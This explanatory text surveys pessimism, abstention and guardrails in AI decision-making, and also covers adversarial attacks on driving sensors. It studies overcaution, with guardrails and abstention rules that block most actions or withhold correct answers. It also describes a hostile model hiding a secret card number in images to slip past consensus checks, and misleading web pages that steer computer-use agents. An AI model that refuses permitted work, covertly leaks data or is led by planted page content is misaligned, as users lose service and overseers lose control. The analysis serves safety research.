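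A spread of 0.5 between an ensemble's predictions may be large in one task and trivial in another, so the spread needs a scale. UNIQ sets one by measuring the ensemble's prediction errors on held-out data and taking a high quantile of them. It then divides the spread in each state by this quantile. When the result is well above 1, the ensemble disagrees by more than its usual error, and UNIQ becomes more cautious. This calibration fixes only the overall scale and does not guarantee that the uncertainty is right in any particular state.

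UNIQ scored higher than IQL on all nine datasets, averaging 85.2 against 81.6. That is well below EDAC's 92.9, though Upadhyay estimates that EDAC needs about ten times as much memory. The gains over IQL were largest for the hopping and walking robots and very small for the third robot, HalfCheetah.

UNIQ also subtracts a multiple of the spread from its training targets, and Upadhyay tested different multiples. With a multiple of 1, the method scored 77.4 on one walking dataset but only 13.7 on a hopping dataset that mixes records from many stages of training. A multiple of zero did better on both, with 82.5 and 58.1, so these scores do not support Upadhyay's conclusion that no single multiple suits every task. Choosing the multiple separately for each task raised the average over four tasks only from 57.7 to 59.4, in a test with one training run per setting.

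The single-run results also fit poorly with the main ones. On the mixed hopping dataset, the full method scored 59.3 in this test but 101.6 in the main comparison, which averages three runs. If the single run were one of those three, the other two would have to average about 123, far above every other method's score on that dataset. Runs were probably scored differently in the two experiments, so the test is weak evidence about how much pessimism is best.

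### Dropping the penalty

Ni and colleagues question whether offline learning needs an explicit penalty. In their first example, a program chooses between two actions 100 times in a row. The first action gives a reward half the time, and the data cover it well. The second is not in the data. A program with a strong enough penalty chooses the first action every time. A Bayesian program accounts for the range of values the second action might have, tries it a few times and keeps whichever action does better.

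Suppose the program tries the second action ten times before deciding. If that action pays off 90% of the time, the program collects about 90 rewards, compared with 50 for the pessimistic program. If it pays off 10% of the time, the program collects about 46. Trying the second action therefore risks losing about 4 rewards for a chance to gain about 40, but only because the program gets many attempts and can tolerate a few failures. The calculation would be very different if one bad try could kill a patient.

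For more complex tasks, Ni and colleagues built NEUBAY, which trains 100 models of the environment on the data, then trains a policy with a memory in simulations run by those models. Each simulation uses a single model throughout, so the policy has to infer which kind of environment it is in, as it would after deployment.

Without a penalty, something else has to keep overestimates under control, and NEUBAY relies on long simulations. After H simulated steps, the estimated value of an action is

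simulated rewards + γᴴ × estimated value of the final state

where γ is slightly less than 1 and makes later rewards count for less. The overestimates come mainly from the last term. If γ is 0.99, that term keeps 95% of its weight after five steps but only about 8% after 256. Many of NEUBAY's simulations run for several hundred steps.

Errors in the models can also build up over a long simulation, so NEUBAY stops a simulation when the models disagree more than they do anywhere in the data. When Ni and colleagues set a stricter limit, at the 90th percentile of the disagreement in the data, the average score on 12 D4RL datasets fell from 80.1 to 22.5. The shorter simulations relied more on the estimated value of the final state, and the overestimates returned.

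Conservative methods still had the best average on all four groups of tasks. In the last two rows, the comparison is with the best conservative method that also learns a model of the environment.

| Tasks | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best conservative method |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL running and hopping | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL running and hopping | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Adroit (a robotic hand) | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
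| AntMaze (a four-legged robot in a maze) | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

NEUBAY set a new best average score on seven of the 33 datasets, and three of these gains were statistically significant. Its success depended heavily on the data. It was among the best methods on 5 of the 11 low-quality datasets and 5 of the 7 with medium quality and fairly broad coverage, but on only 3 of the 15 with medium quality and narrow coverage. This makes sense, since a program has little to gain by departing from records of good behaviour, and if those records cover few situations, it has little basis for predicting what would happen if it did.

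Ni and colleagues also added a penalty to NEUBAY and changed nothing else. The table shows average scores, excluding the Adroit and AntMaze datasets on which the method had no success.

| Penalty weight | D4RL | NeoRL | Adroit | AntMaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.1 | 64.7 | 42.2 | 43.2 |
| 0.04 | 79.8 | 61.5 | 33.7 | 5.0 |
| 0.2 | 80.4 | 59.8 | 34.2 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 73.1 | 58.3 | 38.1 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 57.4 | 42.5 | 34.1 | 12.0 |

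A small penalty barely changed the average D4RL score, and a large one lowered it a lot. But the effect varied widely between datasets. On the medium hopper dataset, where SAC-N had also done badly, NEUBAY scored 54.2 without a penalty and 105.8 with one. In the maze, even the smallest penalty ruined the results, although conservative methods designed differently did much better there than NEUBAY. So whether a penalty helps depends on the rest of the method as well as on the data.

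Ni and colleagues chose two of NEUBAY's settings for each dataset by testing the finished policies in the real simulator. They describe this as common practice, and the methods they compare against were tuned the same way. A hospital that turns to offline learning because it cannot experiment on patients could not do this. It would have to choose the amount of pessimism without seeing the results, so the scores in all of these comparisons are weak evidence of how well each method would do there.

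### A pessimistic value or a pessimistic policy

A reasonable amount of pessimism can also go wrong if the program applies it to the wrong thing. Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026), in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, show this with two actions, x and y, and two possible worlds that both fit the data. The table uses one version of their numbers.

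| | World 1 | World 2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for x | 1 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Reward for y | 0 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Best available reward | 1 | 0.51 | |

Under *value pessimism*, the program assumes it is in the world where the best available reward is lowest, and takes the best action for that world. Here that is world 2, so it chooses y. If world 1 is real, it gets 0 when it could have had 1. Under *policy pessimism*, the program chooses the action whose worst case is best. That action is x, which loses at most 0.02.

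In this example, value pessimism gave the program a cautiously low estimate of what it could achieve, which led it to choose the riskier action. Using a separate lower bound for each action avoids the mistake here, since the bounds are 0.49 for x and 0 for y.

Some algorithms use value pessimism because they estimate only how much reward the best policy would earn in each possible world, which makes it hard to work out how a different policy would do there. Liu and colleagues propose a rule that avoids this limitation. It calculates how far each policy would fall short of the best one in each possible world, then selects the policy whose largest shortfall is smallest. It gives less weight to worlds whose best policy has little support in the data.

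Their second example shows how this rule can lead to a compromise. Action x gives a reward of 1 in the first world and 0 in the second, y does the reverse, and z gives 0.99 in both. The best available reward is 1 in either world, so value pessimism ranks the two worlds equally and chooses x or y. The new rule chooses z, which gives only 0.01 less than the best action in each world.

Even very good value estimates may not be enough to choose safely. Liu and colleagues prove this with a problem in which the program's first decision leads to one of two places. The best action in each place gives a reward of 1, so the two places have the same value. The data cover the best action in the first, but in the second they omit two actions, the best one and one with a reward of −2. The program needs to reach the first place, but it cannot tell from the equal values which decision leads there. The number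 of records it needs can grow without limit as the difference between the two decisions' immediate rewards shrinks, even though only four sets of values are possible and the data cover the best policy.

### How far the comparison with perception goes

Pessimism and the minimum rule both protect against trusting a high estimate that is supported by little evidence. Action B's average of 0.95 and the camera's reading of 85 mph are examples, and acting on a lower estimate prevents the error from doing harm. Both methods will also sometimes miss a real opportunity, such as a better treatment or a road where the limit really is 85 mph.

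A car that lowers its estimate of the speed limit drives more slowly, but a program that lowers all its value estimates by the same amount behaves as before. Pessimism changes behaviour only by lowering some estimates more than others, and it lowers those for unfamiliar actions the most. However, familiar actions can be dangerous too. If a driving log comes from a street where nearly everyone does 50 km/h in a 30 zone, the program has thousands of records of driving at 50 and very few at 30. Crashes are rare enough that the log may not contain one. A pessimistic program could then prefer 50, while a car following the minimum rule would use the 30 on the sign.

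The margin also has a different basis. A lower confidence bound gets its guarantee from the statistics of repeated samples, and its margin shrinks in a known way as records accumulate. A car usually has only one map entry and one reading of the sign, so the minimum rule's protection has to come from using signals that fail separately.

An ensemble of value networks doesn't provide separate signals in that sense. If a camera misread a 35 mph sign as 85 and the log recorded 85 as the limit, every network trained on that log learns from the same wrong limit. The lowest of 50 estimates may be no better than a single one, just as an ensemble of reward models cannot correct an error that all its members share. Extra networks can help a program detect that it has few records of a situation, but detecting that the records are wrong requires a source outside the log, such as a map.

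## Declining to act when estimates disagree

An agent whose estimates disagree can also decline to act on any of them. *Abstention* means giving no output, or handing over to a fallback, when the estimates do not support acting. If a car's camera and map give different speed limits, a car that abstains uses neither number and might ask the driver to set the speed.

Unlike the minimum rule, abstention works even when no estimate is safer to act on than the others, as with the conflicting warfarin tests. It also suits a program that has two proposed answers to a mathematics problem and can pass the problem to a person.

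But abstaining is safe only if there is a safe fallback, such as flying a 737 MAX with MCAS off. The fallback must also stay safe for as long as the abstention lasts. An insulin pump can pause for ten minutes, but not all night. (A later section covers vehicles that stop and wait.)

### Consensus sampling

Abstention is easiest to justify for a model that only produces text or images, since an unanswered request usually causes no more than a delay. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) proposes a way for several such models to produce one output or none. It addresses harm that nobody can find by inspecting the output, such as a secret message hidden in an ordinary-looking picture, so the method ignores the content and uses how likely each model was to produce it.

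The designer has k models and chooses two numbers: s, the number of models assumed to be safe, and R, the maximum number of attempts. The system then follows these steps:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw an output from it.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the k models gives to that output.
3. Accept the output with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these numbers divided by the average of all k.
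4. After a rejection, start again. After R rejections, abstain.

Suppose two safe models each produce output A half the time and output B half the time, while a third model always produces an unsafe output. The three models give A probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. With s = 2, the two smallest average 0.25 and all three average 1/3, so the system accepts A with probability 0.75. The same goes for B. The probabilities for the unsafe output are 0, 0 and 1, and the two smallest average zero, so the system never accepts it. The first step picks a safe model two times in three, so the chance that a round succeeds is

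2/3 × 0.75 = 1/2

With four rounds, the system abstains about 6% of the time (0.5⁴).

| s | Chance of accepting A or B | Chance of accepting the unsafe output | Rounds that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | None |
| 2 | 75% | 0 | Half |
| 3 | 100% | 100% | All |

Setting s to 1 applies the minimum rule to the probabilities. Any model can then block an output by giving it a probability of zero. Here the third model blocks both A and B, so the system always abstains. Setting s to 3 removes this protection, and a third of the outputs are unsafe.

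The guarantee follows from the third step. The chance that a round both draws and accepts a given output is the average of all k probabilities times the acceptance ratio, which leaves just the average of the s smallest. Adding this up over all the unsafe outputs gives at most the average risk of the s safest models, and there are at most R rounds, so

risk ≤ R × average risk of the s safest models

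If two of the three models are safe and each produces the unsafe output once in a million times, the risk over four rounds is at most four in a million, even if the third model produces it every time. This bound doesn't require anyone to define "unsafe" or know which models are safe.

The value of s must be correct. If two of the three models always gave the same unsafe output, the system would accept that output 75% of the time and would never accept A or B. Like the minimum rule, then, the method depends on the models not sharing a flaw. It also needs more good models than the minimum rule does, because two of the three must be safe for it to be of any use.

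### The need for overlap

Safe models must also produce some of the same outputs. If one safe model always gave A and the other always gave B, two of the three models would assign each output a probability of zero, and the system would always abstain.

Kalai and colleagues measure the overlap between safe models by taking the lowest probability any of them gives each output and adding these up, which yields 1 for identical models and 0 for models that share no outputs. They prove that with three models, two of them safe and overlapping by 0.2, the chance of abstaining after R rounds is at most 0.9ᴿ. That is 35% for ten rounds and about 10% for 22. More rounds reduce abstentions but weaken the safety guarantee, because the upper limit on risk grows in proportion to R.

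Ordinary language models may overlap very little on long answers, because there are many ways to word them. The method suits short answers better, and for a yes-or-no decision, overlap is the same as agreement.

An experiment with pictures avoided this difficulty. Two of the three sources were the same image model, Janus-Pro-7B, so they overlapped completely. The third used that model to hide a fictitious 20-digit card number in each picture. Over 30 prompts with s = 2, the system never returned a picture with a hidden number. It abstained on 37% of prompts with one round and on none with four. The worked example above, which has almost the same structure, predicts abstention rates of 50% and 6%. The observed rates are compatible with these predictions because the sample is so small. For the same reason, the true rate of unsafe pictures could still be as high as 12%.

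The guarantee covers one answer at a time. Each answer can leak at most log₂(R + 1) bits of a secret, about 2.3 bits when R is 4. The card number takes 67 bits, so a hostile model would need at least 29 answers to reveal it. The guarantee would not protect an agent for long if the agent called the system thousands of times a day.

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) presents a variant that never abstains. The system keeps the rejected outputs, and if all R rounds fail, it shortlists those that came closest to acceptance. It then returns the one with the highest total probability from the n − s models that rate it highest, where n is the number of models. This is meant to rescue good outputs that a hostile model has tried to veto. The limit on risk gains a second term,

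(1 − Z)ᴿ × ρ

where Z is the chance that a round succeeds and ρ is the chance that the final phase returns something unsafe. The paper reports better safety and usefulness than the original method in its experiments, and the extra term does shrink quickly as R grows. With few rounds it can be large. In the example with A and B, a single round would return the unsafe output whenever the system drew it, a third of the time, which is no better than picking a model at random. Four rounds would reduce this to about 4%, whereas the original method would abstain in those cases. The variant therefore makes sense only where a missing answer is itself costly.

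### Asking a mentor

An agent may need to act even when it is unsure. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes a learning agent that can ask a *mentor*, a person or a trusted program, to choose an action on its behalf.

The agent keeps a list of theories about how the world responds to actions, each with a probability that it updates as it observes more. It selects theories from most to least probable until their combined probability exceeds β. It then chooses the plan whose lowest predicted reward under those theories is highest. An invented example shows how β controls the agent's caution. The entries are the rewards that each theory predicts.

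| Action | Theory 1 (60%) | Theory 2 (30%) | Theory 3 (8%) | Theory 4 (2%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| New | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.9 |

The new action earns more on average, about 0.80 against 0.48 for the familiar one. With β at 95%, the agent considers the first three theories. Under these, the familiar action earns at least 0.4 and the new one might earn nothing, so the agent takes the familiar action. With β at 50%, it considers only the first theory and takes the new action.

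If every action's worst case is zero, the agent defers to the mentor. It also defers when the mentor might do much better. To check this, it randomly picks a theory of the world and a theory of the mentor's behaviour, according to their probabilities, and tests whether the mentor would beat the agent's own worst case by more than a random margin. Without this check, a pessimistic agent would never learn that an unfamiliar action is good. The offline programs described earlier have the same problem, but they have no mentor to defer to.

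Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as the mentor, and that its chance of asking for help falls towards zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause an event that has not happened before, even if its designers never thought of it.

The proof of the last result relies on the fact that, for any event that has never happened, some theory matches the real world exactly until the event occurs and then predicts zero reward forever. Observations so far fit this theory as well as they fit the true theory, so its probability stays at a fixed fraction of the true theory's. If β is high enough, the agent always includes it. Any plan that would cause the event then has a worst case of zero, so the agent either picks another plan or defers to the mentor.

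"High enough" can be very high. The chance that the guarantee fails is at most

(1 − β) / (c × w)

where w is the initial probability of the true theory and c is the imagined theory's initial probability as a fraction of w. If w is 1% and c is one in a thousand, keeping the chance of failure below 1% takes a β of 99.99999%. A β of 95% guarantees nothing. A long initial period in which the mentor makes all the decisions would help by raising the probability of the true theory.

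The proof also assumes that the true theory is on the list. The mentor has to be trustworthy too, because the theorem does not rule out the mentor causing the event. Nobody can run the agent except with very simple sets of theories. The performance results describe the long run, but they include no estimate of how long that is.

### Blocking actions that might do harm

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, put similar caution into a separate guardrail, which blocks an action if its probability of harm is too high under any sufficiently plausible theory. They compare this to a committee whose members hold different theories, one of which is correct, though nobody knows which. If the most worried member thinks the risk is acceptable, so does the member with the correct theory. The guardrail follows the minimum rule, with the highest estimate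 of harm as the most cautious one.

In practice, some theories are more plausible than others, so the guardrail needs a cut-off. It ranks the theories by probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the total for that theory and all the likelier ones. Suppose the four theories in the table above predict harm from some action with probabilities of 0.1%, 0.5%, 5% and 0.1%, and the guardrail blocks an action if any theory it keeps puts the probability of harm above 1%. The third theory's share is 8/98, or about 8%, so the guardrail keeps that theory and blocks the action if α is 5%, but drops the theory and allows the action if α is 10%. A guardrail that used the average prediction, about 0.6%, would also allow the action.

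If α is less than δ times the true theory's initial probability, the true theory stays among those kept with probability at least 1 − δ. As long as it does, the highest prediction of harm among the kept theories is at least as high as the true theory's.

The team tested the guardrail on a simulated agent choosing among ten actions with unknown rewards. Any reward above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the run, so the agent's goal conflicted with safety. There were 1,024 possible theories, all equally likely at the start, so a 95% guarantee would need an α below about 0.005%. With α close to zero, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so the agent rarely caused an explosion but collected little reward. Explosions were common when α was close to 1, because the guardrail blocked few actions. Intermediate values did about as well as using the average prediction, sometimes with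 more explosions and less reward. In this test, considering the worst plausible theory clearly improved safety only at settings that blocked almost every action.

Limiting the risk of each action does not keep the total risk of a run low. If every action carried a 10% risk of death, an agent that took 25 actions would have a 93% chance of dying. The paper lists overcaution as an unsolved problem, because some simple theories may keep predicting harm from harmless actions however much data the agent collects. It also lists errors in the risk estimates, which an agent might learn to exploit.

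Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, use a guardrail that takes the effect of abstaining into account. Their system answers questions by predicting probabilities, and it withholds an answer if

log-odds of harm if released − log-odds of harm if withheld ≥ α

α is a threshold for extra risk, and the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). If releasing an answer carries a 2% risk and withholding it carries a 1% risk, their log-odds differ by about 0.7, so a system with α = 0.5 would withhold the answer.

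The paper explicitly assumes that withholding is the conservative option and that nothing happens when the system abstains. Where abstaining is risky, the threshold needs a separate analysis, and an agent needs a cautious default action. The proposed limit on total risk is also relative to a system that always abstains, which is reassuring for a system that answers questions but much less so for one that controls a moving car. The safety argument leaves out harm from mistakes caused by too little data, and these include many of the perception errors that the minimum rule is meant to catch.

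### How well abstention separates right from wrong

A system that abstains whenever its models disagree will still act when they all make the same error. Two studies from 2026 tried to catch some of these errors, and both measured how many correct answers they lost by doing so.

In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) had three language models discuss ten-option multiple-choice questions over four rounds. Each model gave a probability for every option, and the system averaged these across the models. It then put every option above a threshold probability into a prediction set. The threshold was chosen on separate questions so that the set would include the right answer about 95% of the time. If the set contained only one option, the system acted on it, and if it contained several, the system passed them to a person.

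After the last round, the models all gave the same wrong answer to 586 of the 4,158 questions and the right answer to 3,434. The table shows how often the system would have declined to act in these cases because the set held more than one option.

| Subject | Wrong agreements caught | Correct agreements rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 97.5% | 95.9% |
| Health | 88.1% | 69.3% |
| Engineering | 88.0% | 41.1% |
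| Physics | 70.7% | 8.4% |
| Mathematics | 11.4% | 0.6% |
| All eight subjects | 81.9% | 31.9% |

Overall, the system caught about 480 errors and rejected about 1,095 correct answers, or 2.3 correct answers for each error. These totals overstate the system's skill, because much of its apparent skill comes from declining in hard subjects and acting in easy ones. In law it rejected nearly every answer, right or wrong. A simpler rule, acting only if the top option's average probability was at least 95%, did about as well, catching 79.4% of the errors and rejecting 26.8% of the correct answers. The more elaborate method adds a guarantee about how often the set contains the right answer, and a shortlist for the person who takes over. The guarantee holds only on average across all questions, and it no longer holds if the system stops the discussion as soon as a single option is left.

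Discussion can also remove the disagreement that abstention relies on. Of the 1,963 questions on which the models initially disagreed, 23.9% ended in unanimous agreement on a wrong answer. A designer who wants to use disagreement as a warning should therefore record each model's estimate before the models share them.

*Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) studied eight answers drawn from the same model to each medical question. Such answers count for far less than eight independent votes. On one set of exam questions, all eight agreed at once 59% of the time, and 100 of these 746 unanimous answers were wrong. On a set of expert-level questions, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

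The team looked for signs that the agreed answers were wrong. One test checked whether the eight explanations supported each other. Another searched for evidence against the answer and asked the model again. Wrong answers changed 14.0% to 26.5% of the time, and correct ones 3.3% to 5.5%. A change is still weak evidence of an error because correct answers are much more common. At those rates, about 14 to 27 of the 100 wrong answers would change, along with about 21 to 36 of the 646 correct ones.

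Using both tests, the system answered about 55% of the unanimous questions, and 9.0% of those answers were wrong, compared with 13.4% if it had answered them all. At those rates, the system would avoid about 63 errors across the 746 questions but withhold about 270 correct answers, more than four for each error avoided. The method also certifies a maximum error rate, but here that maximum was 15%, higher than the error rate without any abstention. The trade may be worthwhile if a doctor promptly answers the withheld questions, but it may not be if nobody does.

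### Checking a screen image against the page

Programs that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking can misread the screen, just as a camera system can misread a sign. A web page provides a second signal, the DOM (Document Object Model), which is the structured list of elements the browser uses to draw the page. A button that looks like part of the page may appear in the DOM as part of an advertisement.

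In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tested this as a cross-check. One model writes a complete plan, with branches for different situations, before the agent looks at the screen. A second model then reads the screen and finds where to click. Text on a page cannot add steps to the plan, but a misleading page can still make the agent take the wrong branch. To prevent this, one checking model compares each proposed click with the DOM, and another, usually from a different company, compares it with the screenshot. If either detects a likely attack, the agent stops and gives the user a record of what it did.

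The DOM check stopped one form of deceptive advertisement but not another, and deliberate attacks could defeat both checks. Broadening the checks caused so many false alarms that the agent became much less useful. The tests were small, with ten runs of one attack and 17 harmless tasks, but the result is unsurprising because the picture and the DOM come from the same website, which makes them less independent than a road sign and a map.

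Planning in advance also nearly doubled the amount of text the models had to process, and adding the screenshot check raised it to about 6.6 times that of an undefended agent. Stopping is safe when the agent is only looking something up. But if it has cancelled one flight and not yet booked the replacement, stopping may leave the user worse off than if the agent had never started.

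## Deliberate manipulation of one or several signals

An attacker can choose which signals to falsify and by how much, so error rates from ordinary use are a poor guide to the risk of manipulation. Even if the signals would almost never all be too high by accident, an attacker who can reach every signal on a road can make them all too high. A designer therefore needs to know how many signals an attacker would have to falsify and how hard each one is to reach.

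### How many false readings each rule survives

The earlier counts of accidental errors apply to false readings too. Say that a rule *survives* an attack if its result stays within the range of the readings that the attacker left alone. A rule that uses the kth lowest of n readings then survives

n − k readings falsified upwards and k − 1 falsified downwards

even if both happen at once. The minimum rule (k = 1) survives n − 1 readings falsified upwards, but a single low one defeats it. With 2f + 1 signals, the median survives f false readings in either direction.

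| Signals | Rule | Survives upwards | Survives downwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Minimum | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | Second-lowest (the median) | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | Minimum | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | Second-lowest | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | Median | 2 | 2 |

The last two columns always add up to n − 1, so more protection in one direction means less in the other unless the designer adds signals.

Suppose all five signals correctly give 35 mph. If an attacker makes three of them read 85, the minimum and the second-lowest are still 35, but the median is 85. If the attacker instead makes one read 5, the minimum falls to 5, but the other two rules still give 35. With five signals, the second-lowest looks like a good compromise, because no single false reading can change the result.

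Taking the second-lowest estimate also ignores a single correct warning. If a road crew has just put up a temporary 25 sign and only the camera has detected it, the minimum is 25 but the second-lowest is still 35. The counts in the table assume that every signal the attacker leaves alone is right. Ordinary errors count toward the same totals, so if the map is already out of date and too high, the attacker needs to falsify one fewer signal.

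Some methods tolerate fewer false readings than the median. *Quantum-Enhanced Distributed Sensor Fusion* (2026) describes the Brooks-Iyengar algorithm, in which each sensor reports a range and the system picks the value that lies in the most ranges. It tolerates false reports from fewer than a third of the sensors, so a system with three sensors can tolerate none and a system with five can tolerate one. Limits like this are typical of networks in which a faulty sensor can send different readings to different computers. A car that gathers every reading in one computer avoids that problem.

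The counts also show how much effort an attack would take. As an invented example, suppose that falsifying a signal in either direction takes 1 unit of effort for a sign, 20 for the speed of the traffic and 100 for the map. Under the minimum rule, making the car drive too fast takes 121 units and making it crawl takes 1. Under the median, either takes 21. A fourth signal would increase the effort needed to make the car drive too fast under the minimum rule, but it could never increase the effort needed to make it crawl.

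Repeated readings by one camera follow a similar pattern. Wang and colleagues tested traffic-sign recognition in four production cars and found that three kept a detected sign in memory until the car passed its location, even if the sign had been out of sight for a minute. To hide a real sign from such a car, an attacker has to fool the camera every time it could detect the sign, but the camera has to detect a false sign only once. If an attack has a 50% chance of working at each of five independent readings, it hides a real sign about 3% of the time and creates a false one about 97% of the time. Keeping signs in memory errs towards caution for stop signs, but a car could also store a false 85 mph sign.

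### Forcing a car to brake or stop

The minimum rule makes it harder for an attacker to cause a dangerous act but easier to halt the agent. Abstaining when signals disagree has the same weakness, because one false reading is enough to create a disagreement.

An abstract published by the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR, 2020) reports that researchers used false images to fool a Tesla Model X and Mobileye's 630 PRO driver-assistance system, with effects that included braking. In Ben Gurion University's *Split-Second 'Phantom' Images Can Fool Tesla's Autopilot*, the researcher Yisroel Mirsky says that the driver may not notice the image. A driver who sees nothing wrong cannot act as the second check the way McAfee's driver did.

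In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) tested a car running Autoware, an open-source driving system, at 8 km/h in a car park. In every successful attack, the car stopped for an obstacle that existed only in its lidar data. In one arrangement, the false obstacle appeared so late that the car braked very hard, which could cause a rear-end collision in traffic. Autoware worked as designed, since stopping is the right response to an obstacle in the road.

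*Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl, 2025) uses simulation to compare missed obstacles with false ones. When the car's lidar failed to detect the vehicle ahead for more than 0.4 seconds on a highway, the car crashed in 27.3% of runs. False obstacles caused emergency braking in 41.8% of highway runs. The danger in those cases came from the surrounding traffic, and in 38.7% of the affected runs the gap between vehicles fell below 1.2 seconds just after the car braked. The results support treating a possible obstacle as real, but they also show that an attacker can exploit this caution to create a hazard.

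In 72.6% of the false braking events, the imaginary obstacle lasted less than 0.3 seconds. Ganiuly and colleagues therefore made the car wait until an obstacle had persisted briefly before braking hard. They report fewer false emergency responses with this and two other safeguards in place. But if the obstacle is real, a car at 100 km/h travels about 8 metres towards it in 0.3 seconds. An attacker can also defeat the safeguard by maintaining the illusion for longer. In *PHANTOM* (2025), another simulation study, the false images took effect so close to the car that, at 50 mph, only 0.18 seconds remained to react.

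People have already used the caution of robotaxis against them. *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that a man in Denver has repeatedly trapped Waymo's driverless cars with ordinary traffic cones and thrown eggs at them. Stumpf, in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*, reports about 30 eggings since September. Waymo estimated its losses at about $2,000, and the district attorney's office did not press charges because it saw no damage. Better sensors would not have helped, because the cars correctly detected real cones and treated them as marking a closed area, as cones usually do.

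A forced stop is more serious when someone is inside. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) recounts a San Francisco passenger's description of sitting in an immobilised Waymo for about ten minutes while two vandals attacked it and shattered the windscreen. The passenger could not sound the horn or get customer service to move the car. A human driver might have edged away, but a car that stays still whenever someone is nearby cannot do so, even when staying still endangers its passenger.

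One remedy is to let a passenger or remote operator override the stop. But an attacker who controlled the override could make the car move when it should not, so the override needs at least as much protection as the signals it overrides. Another remedy is a milder automatic response. Yahia and colleagues suggest that a car could slow down when its sensors conflict and wait for later readings to resolve the conflict. On a motorway, this gives following drivers more time to react than an emergency stop would.

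### Why one false input can fool several models

An attacker can fool the model in a particular car without having access to it. An *adversarial input* is an input altered to make a model err, and it *transfers* if it also fools a model that the attacker did not use to create it. McAfee's stickers, for example, transferred from a laboratory classifier to a Tesla.

A simple calculation shows why similar models are vulnerable to the same inputs. For very small changes to an image, a model's score changes roughly in proportion to how closely the change lines up with the direction to which the model is most sensitive. If an attacker picks the worst direction for model A, and the worst direction for model B is at an angle θ to it, the damage to B is about

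cos θ × the damage from an equally small change aimed at B

If the two directions are the same, the attack has its full effect on B. When they are 60° apart, it has half the effect, and at 90° almost none. Models trained on the same images, or started from the same pretrained network, tend to rely on similar features, which makes a small angle more likely.

*Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that adversarial inputs transfer well between smaller and larger versions of one design, such as EfficientNet-B0 and EfficientNet-B7, and between models hardened by training on such inputs. Hardening all members of an ensemble in the same way may therefore make their remaining weaknesses more alike. The three traffic-sign networks described earlier had different designs but the same training images, and all of them lost much of their accuracy under attack.

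*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that images altered using publicly available models also fooled closed commercial models in production. Shown an original picture and its altered version side by side, Grok 4.2 and ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking both stated confidently that the pictures showed different people.

However, transfer is far from certain. Wang and colleagues found that sign-hiding methods were mostly ineffective on production cars, although the same methods had averaged 51.6% success against other research models in the original papers. The two attacks that did work succeeded every time, and both hid stop signs from the same car. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) cites Katzir and Elovici, who concluded that it is nearly impossible to predict reliably whether a given input will fool an unseen model.

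Resisting attacks built on a single public model is also weak evidence that a sign reader is secure. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found that an attack's success depends on the pairing of the model it was built on with the model it targets. A shared underlying network mattered more for one type of attack, and shared pretraining and training data for another. A model that resists attacks built on one source may do so only because the two models differ, and attacks built on another source could still fool it easily.

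### Signals with different physics and suppliers

Adding a different kind of sensor usually hinders an attacker more than adding another model that uses the same camera. Yahia and colleagues pointed a thermal camera at the place where their lidar detected a false vehicle, and the camera showed only the temperature of the surroundings. Thermal cameras have low resolution, though, and work less well with rain on the lens or on hot days when objects and background are equally warm.

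How a system uses the extra sensor also matters. In the dark, an ordinary camera may miss an obstacle that lidar detects correctly, so a system that discards every unconfirmed lidar detection will sometimes discard a real hazard. The minimum rule keeps these detections, even though some will be false.

Separate suppliers help for a similar reason. If one company provides both the map and the software that reads signs, an attacker who breaks into that company may be able to falsify both. With two suppliers, the attacker has to break into both, unless the suppliers buy their data or software from the same source.

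Combining sensors inside one trained model may not provide the same protection. Yang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion Model in Autonomous Driving*, made a car undetectable to a model that used both sensors by changing only the lidar data. If each sensor had its own detector and the vehicle braked when either one detected a car, the detector using the unaltered camera data could have triggered the brakes.

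In *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), some fusion methods held simple lidar attacks to a success rate below 1%. But a subtler attack, which kept the false lidar data consistent with the camera image, compromised all eight detection algorithms in the study, including those that used both sensors.

### Attacks on several sensors at once

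An attacker can sometimes falsify several signals with one method, which may take less effort than falsifying each separately. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, made a single object that both camera and lidar failed to detect. They tested it on the fusion algorithms in two open-source driving systems, Baidu Apollo and Autoware.AI. In simulation, a car running Apollo hit the object in all 100 runs but never hit a normal traffic cone. Objects made to fool one fusion algorithm also fooled others about 75% of the time.

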